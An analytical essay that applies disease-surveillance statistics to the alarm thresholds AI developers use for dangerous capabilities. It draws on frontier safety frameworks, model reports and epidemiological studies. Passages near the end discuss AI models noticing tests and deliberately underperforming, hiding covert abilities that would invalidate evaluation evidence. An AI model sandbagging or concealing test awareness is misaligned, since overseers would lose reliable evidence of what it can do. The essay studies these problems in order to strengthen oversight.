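# Setting alarm thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities with the methods of disease surveillance

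## Disease surveillance and AI capability thresholds

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about illness so that someone can act on it. Health agencies use it to measure how much harm a disease does, to judge whether a vaccination campaign is working and, most familiarly, to notice outbreaks early. As early as the seventeenth century, parish clerks in London compiled weekly Bills of Mortality, lists of deaths and their causes, from which readers tried to infer how bad the plague was. *Progress and challenges in infectious disease surveillance and early warning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted in 1986, which includes getting the data promptly to the people who need it.

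Capability thresholds for artificial intelligence are much newer than alarm thresholds for disease. Companies that build the most advanced AI models run capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a beginner to make a biological weapon or to attack computer networks. Since late 2023, several companies have published scaling policies, also called frontier safety frameworks, which link certain capabilities to required safeguards. Like health agencies, AI companies have to decide in advance what level of a noisy measurement should trigger action, and false alarms and missed threats are harmful in both fields.

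### From case report to response

A health agency learns of only some of the infections in an outbreak. Some infected people develop symptoms, some of those see a doctor, and doctors test some of those. Shen and colleagues picture this as a pyramid, with fewer people at each stage. The agency compares the number of reports it receives with a baseline, the number it would expect if nothing unusual were happening. If the reports exceed the baseline by more than a preset margin, the agency raises an alarm.

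At this stage the alarm means only that the number is unusual. Investigators still have to find out whether the cases are real and what connects them, since a new laboratory test can raise a count just as a new pathogen can. If the outbreak is real, health officials respond, for example by isolating patients, vaccinating their contacts or withdrawing a contaminated food. Every step takes time. In October 2024 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began falling ill with fever, headache and cough, and it took until December to identify the cause as an acute respiratory infection complicated by malaria. Even when the cause is known, officials still have to decide what to do. Chinese scientists had identified a new coronavirus by 7 January 2020, but the authorities did not close off Wuhan until 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week after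 that.

Four measures describe how well an alarm works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm.
- Specificity is the share of event-free periods, or of harmless models, that raise no alarm.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real.
- Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the alarm.

An alarm can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm's specificity was 83%, but its sensitivity was only 33%, so it missed two in three cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning that about seven of every eight alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis.

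### If-then commitments and tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained the reasoning behind AI thresholds in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X (the tripwire), safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only in a form that reliably prevented determined users from extracting the advice. The developer would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A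 developer unable to do this should neither release the model nor keep it.

The commitment was attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected such a model within a year and people who thought one would never arrive could both accept it, because the doubters thought it would require little beyond the testing.

Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is hard. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model, some money and basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky described progressively simpler alternatives, from laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen to plain questions about biology and chemistry. Most evaluations in 2024 were of the simpler kinds, and their tasks were easier than the tripwire itself. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but doing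 well doesn't show that it is close. Karnofsky therefore suggested a "buffer", meaning that the developer acts when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

Where should the tripwires go? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed some criteria. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, and the safeguards against it should be difficult enough to need preparation. The damage should be large, too: Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Six candidates came out of this:

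- advising a nonexpert on chemical or biological weapons
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for its effect
- strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

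Karnofsky wanted to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, so that designers of cheaper tests would know what they were approximating. He also observed, without blaming the companies, that they had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Epidemiology can fill only part of that gap. Outbreak statistics are of little help in deciding how much capability is too much, because that depends on how weapons, networks and attackers work. They are more useful once that is settled, for deciding which test result should raise the alarm.

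Developers kept using capability thresholds after these early drafts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The firms use thresholds to mark where a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still relies mainly on such thresholds, and the company added a lower tier for risks that are significant but less severe. Developers differ in what they promise to do when a model reaches a threshold.

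### The danger level and the alarm threshold

The word "threshold" can mean either the danger level or the alarm threshold. The danger level, which nobody observes directly, is the true capability at which serious harm becomes possible without new safeguards. The alarm threshold is a measured result, such as a test score, at which the developer raises the alarm. A developer has good reason to set the alarm threshold below the danger level, because it tests only now and then and needs time to build safeguards.

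Google DeepMind calls the danger level a Critical Capability Level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. The company designs its alarm, an "alert threshold", to trip when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) undertook to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. In a talk titled *Dangerous Capability Evals*, one of its researchers said that the tests were definitely not at the point where radical action would be justified.

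Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level. The company tested the model on hard cybersecurity challenges pitched at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 in the older set but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. These results met the alert threshold. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, found it acceptable to deploy and kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place.

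Whether this was a false alarm depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect a model at the danger level, the alarm was false, and so were the cyber alerts for two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If it is meant to detect a model that could reach that level before the next assessment, the alarm may well have been correct, and only the capabilities of later versions could settle it. Anyone reporting a sensitivity or positive predictive value for such a system has to choose between these definitions first.

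Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that it had not. The company then revised its framework to track real-world harm more closely, and under the revised version the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the alert threshold. The change makes the two results hard to compare, just as a health agency would struggle to compare two winters if it had changed its definition of a case between them.

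### The two systems side by side

The pairings in the table are inferences from how the two systems work.

| Part of the system | Disease surveillance | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Case counts | Test scores |
| Event | An outbreak | A model crosses the danger level |
| Lag | Reporting lag: from the event to its appearance in the data | Evaluation lag: from the model's gaining the capability to a test result that shows it |
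| Baseline | Seasonal: the usual count for the time of year | Rising trend: the score to expect at the recent pace of progress |
| Investigation | Field visits and laboratory confirmation | Harder tests and expert review |

The baseline row fits least well. An influenza agency can learn what a normal January looks like from past winters, but an AI score that would have stood out one year can be ordinary the next. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The alarms also have to detect different things, because an outbreak is a departure from the baseline, while a model can cross the danger level while exactly on trend.

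### Where the comparison breaks down

A disease agency can stand down when an outbreak ends, as people recover or die, immunity builds up and the season turns, but an AI capability usually persists once it appears. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in media-reported AI incidents. Reports of self-driving car incidents rose after fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles in 2016 and 2018, then fell back within six to twelve months. After adjustment for media attention and the spread of the tools, incidents involving deepfakes (convincing fake images, voices or video) shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed up for all 43 remaining months of data. Regulators could contact the few companies that ran self-driving fleets, but nobody could recall deepfake software that users had already copied thousands of times. Incident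 counts are an indirect guide to capability, but the same problem applies to AI models. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it cannot take back weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. If monitoring misses the point at which a model crosses a capability threshold, the resulting harm may therefore continue for years.

Capability data are also scarce. An influenza agency can draw on weekly counts from many places over many winters. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier judgement. A test can contain only a few challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four on stealth, meaning the ability to act without being noticed, so one more success would have doubled its score. Real crossings of the danger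 level are even rarer, so a developer has no list of past events for checking its alarm, as an agency does when it counts how many of twenty past outbreaks its rule would have caught.

Finally, an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, whereas a virus behaves the same whether or not a nurse takes a swab. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of weapons risks. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when patients conceal symptoms or governments suppress reports, but there people hide the information, rather than the pathogen itself. Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct for a model that underperforms every time.

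### Earlier attempts to borrow from public health

Several writers have applied ideas from public health to AI governance, but mostly for purposes other than setting capability thresholds. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Akash Wasil drew on American pandemic preparedness to argue for drills, clearer agency roles and a plan for how the government should respond once an evaluation sets off an alarm. The essay does not cover the statistics of detection. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes surveillance with escalation thresholds, but only for AI systems in hospitals. Tempest-Walters (2025), in the concept paper *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes scoring the advice that deployed systems give to professionals on a common scale, to reveal patterns of bad advice across thousands of cases. The scores measure how well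 the advice fits policy and evidence, not what a model can do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, comes closer to an automatic trigger by proposing safeguards that tighten as capabilities grow faster, but takes the design from banking regulation.

Abraham and colleagues took the statistical methods furthest. They corrected incident counts for late reporting, divided them by a measure of use such as miles driven, and tried to infer from the result whether a type of harm was in a rare, expanding or established phase. For self-driving cars, they checked the method against the collision reports that California requires by law. The phases inferred from media reports matched those inferred from the official record in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. They concluded that experts should declare the phase, using the statistics as one input, and that a count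 alone should not trigger the decision. They studied harms that had already happened, and did not consider capability tests or what score should raise an alarm before any harm occurs.

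## How often an alarm is right

An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Harmless cases then far outnumber real ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

### Rare events

Suppose 100 of 2,000 models, or 5%, are past the danger level, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 dangerous models, but also for 5% of the 1,900 harmless ones, or 95 false alarms. Of the 185 alarms, 90 are real, so the positive predictive value is 49%.

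Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any starting figures. Let p be the prior, meaning the probability that a model is past the danger level before anyone runs the test. Then:

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The share of alarms that are real equals the share of models that raise a real alarm divided by the share that raise any alarm, real or false. With a 5% prior, even perfect sensitivity would hardly help. Among 2,000 models, 100 of 195 alarms would be real, or 51%. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 95 to 19, and 83% of alarms would be real.

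The prior matters just as much. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

| Prior | Share of alarms that are real, 95% specificity | Share of alarms that are real, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

The hospital sepsis alarm was right only 12% of the time, both because its accuracy was weak and because few of the patients had sepsis. Given the alarm's sensitivity and specificity, the 12% figure implies that about 7% of them had it. If half had had sepsis, the same alarm would have been right about two times in three.

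An alarm that is right half the time can still be useful, because it narrows down which models to investigate. A second test with the same accuracy, run only on the models that set off the first, would raise the share of alarms that are right from 49% to about 94%. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both overrate models that have memorised textbook answers, the second adds little.

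### The price of a higher threshold

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also causes more real events to be missed. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009) measured how many more events were missed, using hepatitis A in Western Australia. They started with a real record of 150 days in 2004, which contained 31 cases and no reported outbreak. They then inserted simulated outbreaks of at least five cases into copies of this record, each starting at a random place and time. Because they had inserted the outbreaks themselves, they knew which alarms were false.

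Watkins and colleagues compared several methods. The simplest were the rules of the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), developed at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which compare new case counts with a short recent baseline. The most elaborate was a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each postcode area is in one of two unobserved states, outbreak or no outbreak, and estimates the probability of an outbreak from recent cases there and in neighbouring areas. They adjusted each method's threshold to give a false alarm on about 5% of outbreak-free days, and then readjusted it to give one on about 1%.

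The table shows the results for 64 small, loosely clustered outbreaks. The detection times count a missed outbreak as 28 days.

| Method | Sensitivity, about 5% false alarms | Sensitivity, about 1% false alarms | Mean days to detection, about 5% | Mean days to detection, about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS rule C2 | 86% | 11% | 9.1 | 25.3 |
| EARS rule C3 | 97% | 27% | 3.8 | 21.7 |
| Cumulative sum, 14 days of data | 97% | 75% | 4.6 | 11.2 |
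| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 100% | 94% | 5.1 | 8.6 |

At the looser setting, there was little reason to prefer the more complicated hidden Markov model, which was slightly slower than C3. At the stricter setting, C2 caught just over one outbreak in ten, while the hidden Markov model still caught 94%. Results were similar for larger, more tightly clustered outbreaks, where moving to the stricter setting lowered C2's detection rate from 93% to 20% and the hidden Markov model's from 99% to 98%.

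The stricter setting made C2's alarms less trustworthy. If the region had one such outbreak a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), C2 would give about 19 false alarms per outbreak caught at the looser setting and about 27 at the stricter one, because its sensitivity fell faster than its false alarm rate. The hidden Markov model would go from about 19 to about 3. So a developer with a weak capability test can't count on a higher pass mark to make its alarms more reliable, and may need a better test.

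The study also shows that detection times are easy to misread. Under the stricter threshold, the average delay among the outbreaks C2 caught fell from 6.0 days to 3.0, but only because C2 missed most of the outbreaks and the average left them out.

The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Watkins and colleagues used one disease and one stretch of background data, assumed that doctors detected every outbreak case on the day symptoms began, and acknowledged that their scenarios might have favoured their own model.

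### Many tests at once

Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that releases eight models a year and tests each for five kinds of danger runs 40 tests. If every model is harmless and each test has a specificity of 95%, the developer has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one false alarm in the year and should expect two on average.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the false alarm rate of each test. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. The paper's main example is a system that checks each resident of a city against 1,000 suspicious attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about one in 30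 decillion, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, so it would flag about 226 residents in a city of a million innocent people.

Capability alarms have the same weakness if a high score on any one of many tests can trigger them. Adding thresholds has a similar effect. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses weapons risks against both its critical level and the newer, lower tier, so one model now has two chances to set off an alarm in that domain.

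A developer could compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm at 5% across 40 tests, each would need a specificity of about 99.9%, and the hepatitis study shows that raising specificity can lower sensitivity. Alternatively, the developer could expect a couple of false alarms a year and set aside staff to investigate them.

The 87% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on related models are not. Two models that share training data may both fail the same flawed test. If each test keeps the same error rate, this dependence makes a year with any false alarms less likely, not more likely as Pollanen writes. The average stays at two false alarms a year, but they cluster, so more years have none and some have several. Several simultaneous alarms are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because one flaw may have caused them all.

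### Alarms that nobody follows up

Investigators can measure specificity only if they find out which alarms were false. Kammerer, Shang and colleagues (2013) faced this problem in *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks*, which tested whether statistical methods could have found nine American outbreaks in routine records. The CDC had helped to investigate these outbreaks in 2008 and 2009. The records included the genetic type of the bacteria, which helps to show whether patients belong to the same chain of infection.

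One method compared a strain's share of a county's tuberculosis cases with its share in the rest of the country. Another added up each month's excess over the expected count, and a third, SaTScan, searched for unusual concentrations inside circles on the map. Between them they detected eight of the nine outbreaks. If the data had arrived without delay, six of the outbreaks would have triggered an alert before the local authorities noticed them, by a median of ten months.

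These results don't show how often either method raises false alarms, because all nine outbreaks were real. In 2009 and 2010, 282 clusters across the country met the alert threshold of the county method and 590 met SaTScan's. Kammerer and colleagues did not know what proportion of either were false, so the county method's alerts could have been mostly right or nearly all wrong. SaTScan raised about twice as many alerts, but both methods caught the same seven of the nine known outbreaks, so sensitivity doesn't show which method is better.

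The remedy is to investigate. Kammerer and colleagues cite a follow-up in which local health authorities examined 24 clusters of at least six cases and judged that six were not outbreaks. An algorithm based on SaTScan had correctly raised no alarm for five of those six, a specificity of 83%. With only six clusters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

The method that added up monthly excesses did have a theoretical false alarm rate. The researchers set its threshold to give one false alarm every 100 months when nothing was wrong. That rate comes from a statistical model of the counts rather than from checked alarms, and it applies to a single strain in a single county. At that rate, an agency watching 1,000 such series should expect about ten false alarms a month.

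### What developers publish

AI developers do not appear to publish the sensitivity or specificity of their capability alarms, though they do publish a good deal about the tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records details such as the tools a model could use, the baselines for comparison and the scoring metrics. Outsiders can use these details to judge whether a test is sensible, but not to work out how often an alarm based on that test would be right.

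Many frameworks lack a threshold precise enough to have an error rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. No framework justified the calibration of its thresholds in advance. Unless a developer specifies which result counts as an alarm, nobody can count how many older models would have triggered one.

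Numerical thresholds alone don't solve the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposed several, some based on the scores of human experts, and most of the models tested exceeded the one for hazardous biological knowledge. Most of those models may have needed stronger safeguards, or the threshold may have been too low. As with the 590 tuberculosis clusters, the number of alarms isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

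Google DeepMind comes closest to publishing a track record, because it reports both its alerts and what it concluded after investigating them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records a cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fourth after three for earlier Gemini models. The company judged that none of the four models had reached the critical level, so the alarm's positive predictive value for detecting models at that level is zero out of four so far. The four are successive versions of similar models, though, so their alerts are closer to one long alert than to four separate ones. Calculating the alarm's specificity would also require a count of the harmless models that raised no alert.

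Anthropic's decisions on biological and chemical weapons depend heavily on expert judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model was probably below this threshold. But they noted that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check. A panel of experts has a false alarm rate, as a numerical test does, but we can't determine it from a single verdict.

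Some developers deliberately accept low specificity in their alarms. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that required stronger safeguards under its policy, and Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released the model with those safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise applies safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a critical level. Raising the alarm on doubt alone is sensible when a miss would do great harm, but it makes the error rate harder to learn, because a developer that has already put the safeguards in place has less reason to find out whether the model needed them.

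### Estimating the error rates

A developer could estimate its false alarm rate by running its current tests on older models that it has good reason to believe are harmless. It would fix the alarm threshold beforehand, test the old models with the same tools and effort as a new one, and count the alarms. For a test that experts judge, it could mix answers from old and new models, hide which is which, and see how often the experts place an old model above the threshold.

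It is hard to find enough harmless models to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If 20 harmless models raise no false alarms, the actual rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the specificity is at least 95% would take 59 harmless models with no false alarms, and showing 99% would take 299. Running the same model many times is no substitute for testing more models, because it measures the randomness in one model's answers, while the developer needs to know how the test performs on new models.

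The choice of old models also affects how accurate an alarm appears. A model that can barely write working code will pass almost any cybersecurity check, so trying the check only on such models can make it look better than it is, just as a flu test looks excellent if researchers try it only on healthy people. A fairer trial would include models that fall just short of the danger level, as a flu trial would include people whose coughs have other causes, but these models are also the hardest for a developer to certify as harmless. Smaller models released alongside a stronger one may help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model less capable than the company's larger ones, so if a larger one is safely below a threshold, an alarm for Sonnet 5 is probably false.

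Estimating sensitivity is harder still, because developers have few or no models they know to be past the danger level. They could plant the event themselves, as in the hepatitis study, for example by training a model in a harmless skill that resembles the dangerous one and checking whether the alarm sounds.

Developers could also pool their results in a shared register of capability alarms, recording each alarm's threshold, the result and whether it was eventually judged correct. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The paper covers failures after release, but a register of alarms would fill a similar gap.

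### False alarms and early alarms

Most places have no outbreak in most weeks, so the prior for any given week is low, and it falls again after an outbreak ends. For AI models, the prior rises from one flagship to the next. Each new flagship is usually more capable than the last, and if that continues, one will probably cross the danger level eventually. By the table above, an alarm from the same test could be right 15% of the time for an early model, when the prior is 1%, and 95% of the time once the prior has reached 50%.

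Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An alarm for that model's successor would therefore be more credible than an alarm for a model several generations earlier, or for a smaller model that does not advance the state of the art. The developer has to set the prior from evidence other than the new test score, such as the results for earlier models, because otherwise it would count that score twice.

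A rising prior also changes what a false alarm means. Suppose that a series crosses the danger level with its eighth model and the alarm sounds at the sixth. The alarm was false when it sounded, but it gave the developer two models' notice. A health agency's false alarm in a quiet week doesn't count as early warning of an unrelated outbreak the next winter. For capability alarms, a more informative measure may therefore be the share that are followed by a confirmed crossing within a set period, such as a year, together with the length of the gap. The period shouldn't be too long, because an alarm that comes too early causes problems of its own.

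Some alarms are wrong, even when a later model in the series turns out to be dangerous. The model that set off the alarm may have scored highly only because its training data contained the answers. Testing it on new questions of the same difficulty can help to detect this. If the high score disappears, the test was at fault, but if it holds up, the model may well be close to the danger level.

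## What a negative test result shows

When a disease surveillance system raises no alarm, either there was no outbreak or the system missed one. Epidemiologists try to tell these apart by estimating how many cases the system would miss. AI developers face the same problem when an evaluation is negative, meaning that the model did not show the dangerous ability being tested.

### Cases that never reach the agency

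Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, distinguish two ways that surveillance misses cases. Under-ascertainment covers infected people who never seek care, often because they have mild symptoms or none. Underreporting covers people who seek care but whose illness goes undiagnosed or is never reported to the health agency. In their worked example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those cases reach the agency. Multiplying the three gives about 30%, so there are about 3.4 infections for each reported case.

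The losses can be much larger. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated that the city had about 18 infections for each reported case in the spring of 2020 (plausible range 12 to 29). Most infected people had symptoms, but only 43% of those met the official criteria for a test, and only 37% of those who met the criteria sought care. The city had about 23 people with symptoms for each reported case under the first set of criteria and about 12 under the last, so reported cases could have doubled without any more people falling ill.

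The estimate of 18 depends heavily on how many of the people who sought care were tested, which the researchers could not measure well. In a survey of residents, about 17% of those who sought care said they got a test. Desta and colleagues thought this was too low, so they used it as a minimum and took 75%, from research on an earlier influenza pandemic, as the most likely figure. If 17% had been right, the city would have had about 70 infections per reported case.

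An agency can't simply borrow another agency's correction for underreporting, either. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* compares reporting rates for 32 pathogens across 52 countries and finds that reporting is more complete for deadlier pathogens and in countries better prepared for epidemics.

A dangerous capability can go uncounted in a similar way. It is counted only if testers set a task that calls for it, the model uses it during the test, and the graders recognise it. The second step depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. They might give it better instructions, more time, suitable software or extra training on the task. As with the Toronto criteria, a change in elicitation can change the result when the capability has stayed the same.

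### Showing that a disease is absent

An agency that tests cattle for a disease can show that the disease is unlikely to infect more than some chosen share of the animals in a region, such as 1%. To prove that the region is free of the disease, it would have to test every animal with a perfect test.

If 1% of the animals are infected and the test finds every infection, a randomly chosen animal has a 1% chance of testing positive. The chance that n animals all test negative is therefore 0.99ⁿ. If the test finds only some infections, the chance of a positive is the prevalence (the share infected) times the sensitivity. The agency keeps sampling until an entirely negative result would be surprising at the chosen prevalence. For 95% confidence, that means a chance of no more than 5%. Solving for n gives:

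n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − prevalence × sensitivity)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. To exclude a prevalence of 1% with 95% confidence, the agency needs 299 samples with a perfect test and 598 with a test that detects half the cases. The formula assumes that the agency picks animals at random and that follow-up tests rule out any false positives.

The 95% means that if at least 1% of the animals were infected, a survey of this size would find at least one of them 95% of the time. It is not the chance that the region is free of the disease, which also depends on how likely the disease was before the survey. If the agency had thought it equally likely that the disease was absent or present in 1% of animals, 299 negative tests would cut the chance that it was present to about 5%. If the agency had been 90% sure that the disease was present, the same results would leave a 31% chance.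 A clean result is therefore less reassuring for a developer's newest flagship than for an early model, because the flagship was more likely to have the dangerous capability before it was tested.

A survey with no positive results also gives little information about infection rates below the one the agency chose. If one animal in 1,000 were infected, 299 perfect tests would find the disease only about a quarter of the time.

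### Repeated attempts at a dangerous task

The same formula can apply when an AI model attempts a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, many times. The success rate that a skilled and determined user could achieve replaces prevalence, and elicitation, the fraction of that rate that testers manage to bring out, replaces sensitivity. If such a user could get the model to succeed 1% of the time but the testers bring out only half of that, they will see one success in 200 attempts on average.

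The table shows how many failed attempts in a row it takes to exclude a given success rate with 95% confidence.

| Success rate to exclude | Full elicitation | Half | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Real evaluations are often much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete 13 newer cybersecurity challenges. If those were a random sample of challenges at that level, the result would rule out a success rate above about 21%. If the testers had also brought out only half of the model's ability, the result would rule out only rates above about 41%.

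The developer needs to rule out lower success rates when an attacker can easily try again after a failure. Someone trying to break into a computer network may be able to run a model hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that works. At a 1% success rate, 299 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may lose weeks on each failure, so a 1% success rate would be much less useful to them.

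A laboratory can measure a test's sensitivity on samples it knows are infected, but a developer rarely knows how well a model could have done. Comparing the results of different teams can at least show that elicitation was poor. If a second team gets twice the success rate from the same model, the first team brought out at most half of the model's ability. But if both teams get the same result, they may both have missed the same ability.

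### When more attempts add nothing

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. This assumption fails if the same problem suppresses the ability every time. For example, the testers may have left out a necessary tool, or the model may refuse the task or deliberately underperform.

Let h be the probability of such a fault. The chance of missing a dangerous model is then:

h + (1 − h) × (1 − success rate × elicitation)ⁿ

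Only the second part shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If h is 10%, the success rate is 1% and elicitation is otherwise perfect, 299 attempts leave a 14.5% chance of missing the ability. Doubling the attempts reduces this only to 10.2%. No number of attempts can bring it below 10%, so the developer can't reach 95% confidence by repeating this test.

In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about the model. In the August 2026 edition, the company acknowledged that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might notice tests more often, than it believed. Neither statement gives a value for h. A low rate of visible test awareness would not establish one either, because a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

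To reduce h, a developer needs tests that would fail for different reasons. It could train a copy of the model directly on the task, which might reveal an ability the model withholds under ordinary instructions. It could also disguise tests as ordinary work, or look for signs of the ability in real use. If two methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if the model recognises both tests, both would fail together, so the gain may be much smaller.

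Laboratories also run a positive control, a sample known to contain the virus, alongside the patients' samples. If that sample tests negative, they discard the whole batch. Capability testers could similarly include tasks in the same field that the model has already shown it can do. Failure on those tasks would reveal a broken set-up or general underperformance, but the control would miss a model that held back only on dangerous tasks.

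### A null result from 153 novices

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology found no significant benefit on its main measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

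The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

This result makes it unlikely that, under the conditions of the trial, the models multiplied novices' chances of completing the sequence by more than about 2.6. It does not rule out the benefit the researchers had designed the trial to detect, which was a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it, a factor of about 2.1.

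The trial was too small because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, which is the trial's equivalent of sensitivity. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less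 weight than the planned one. The AI group also got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group.

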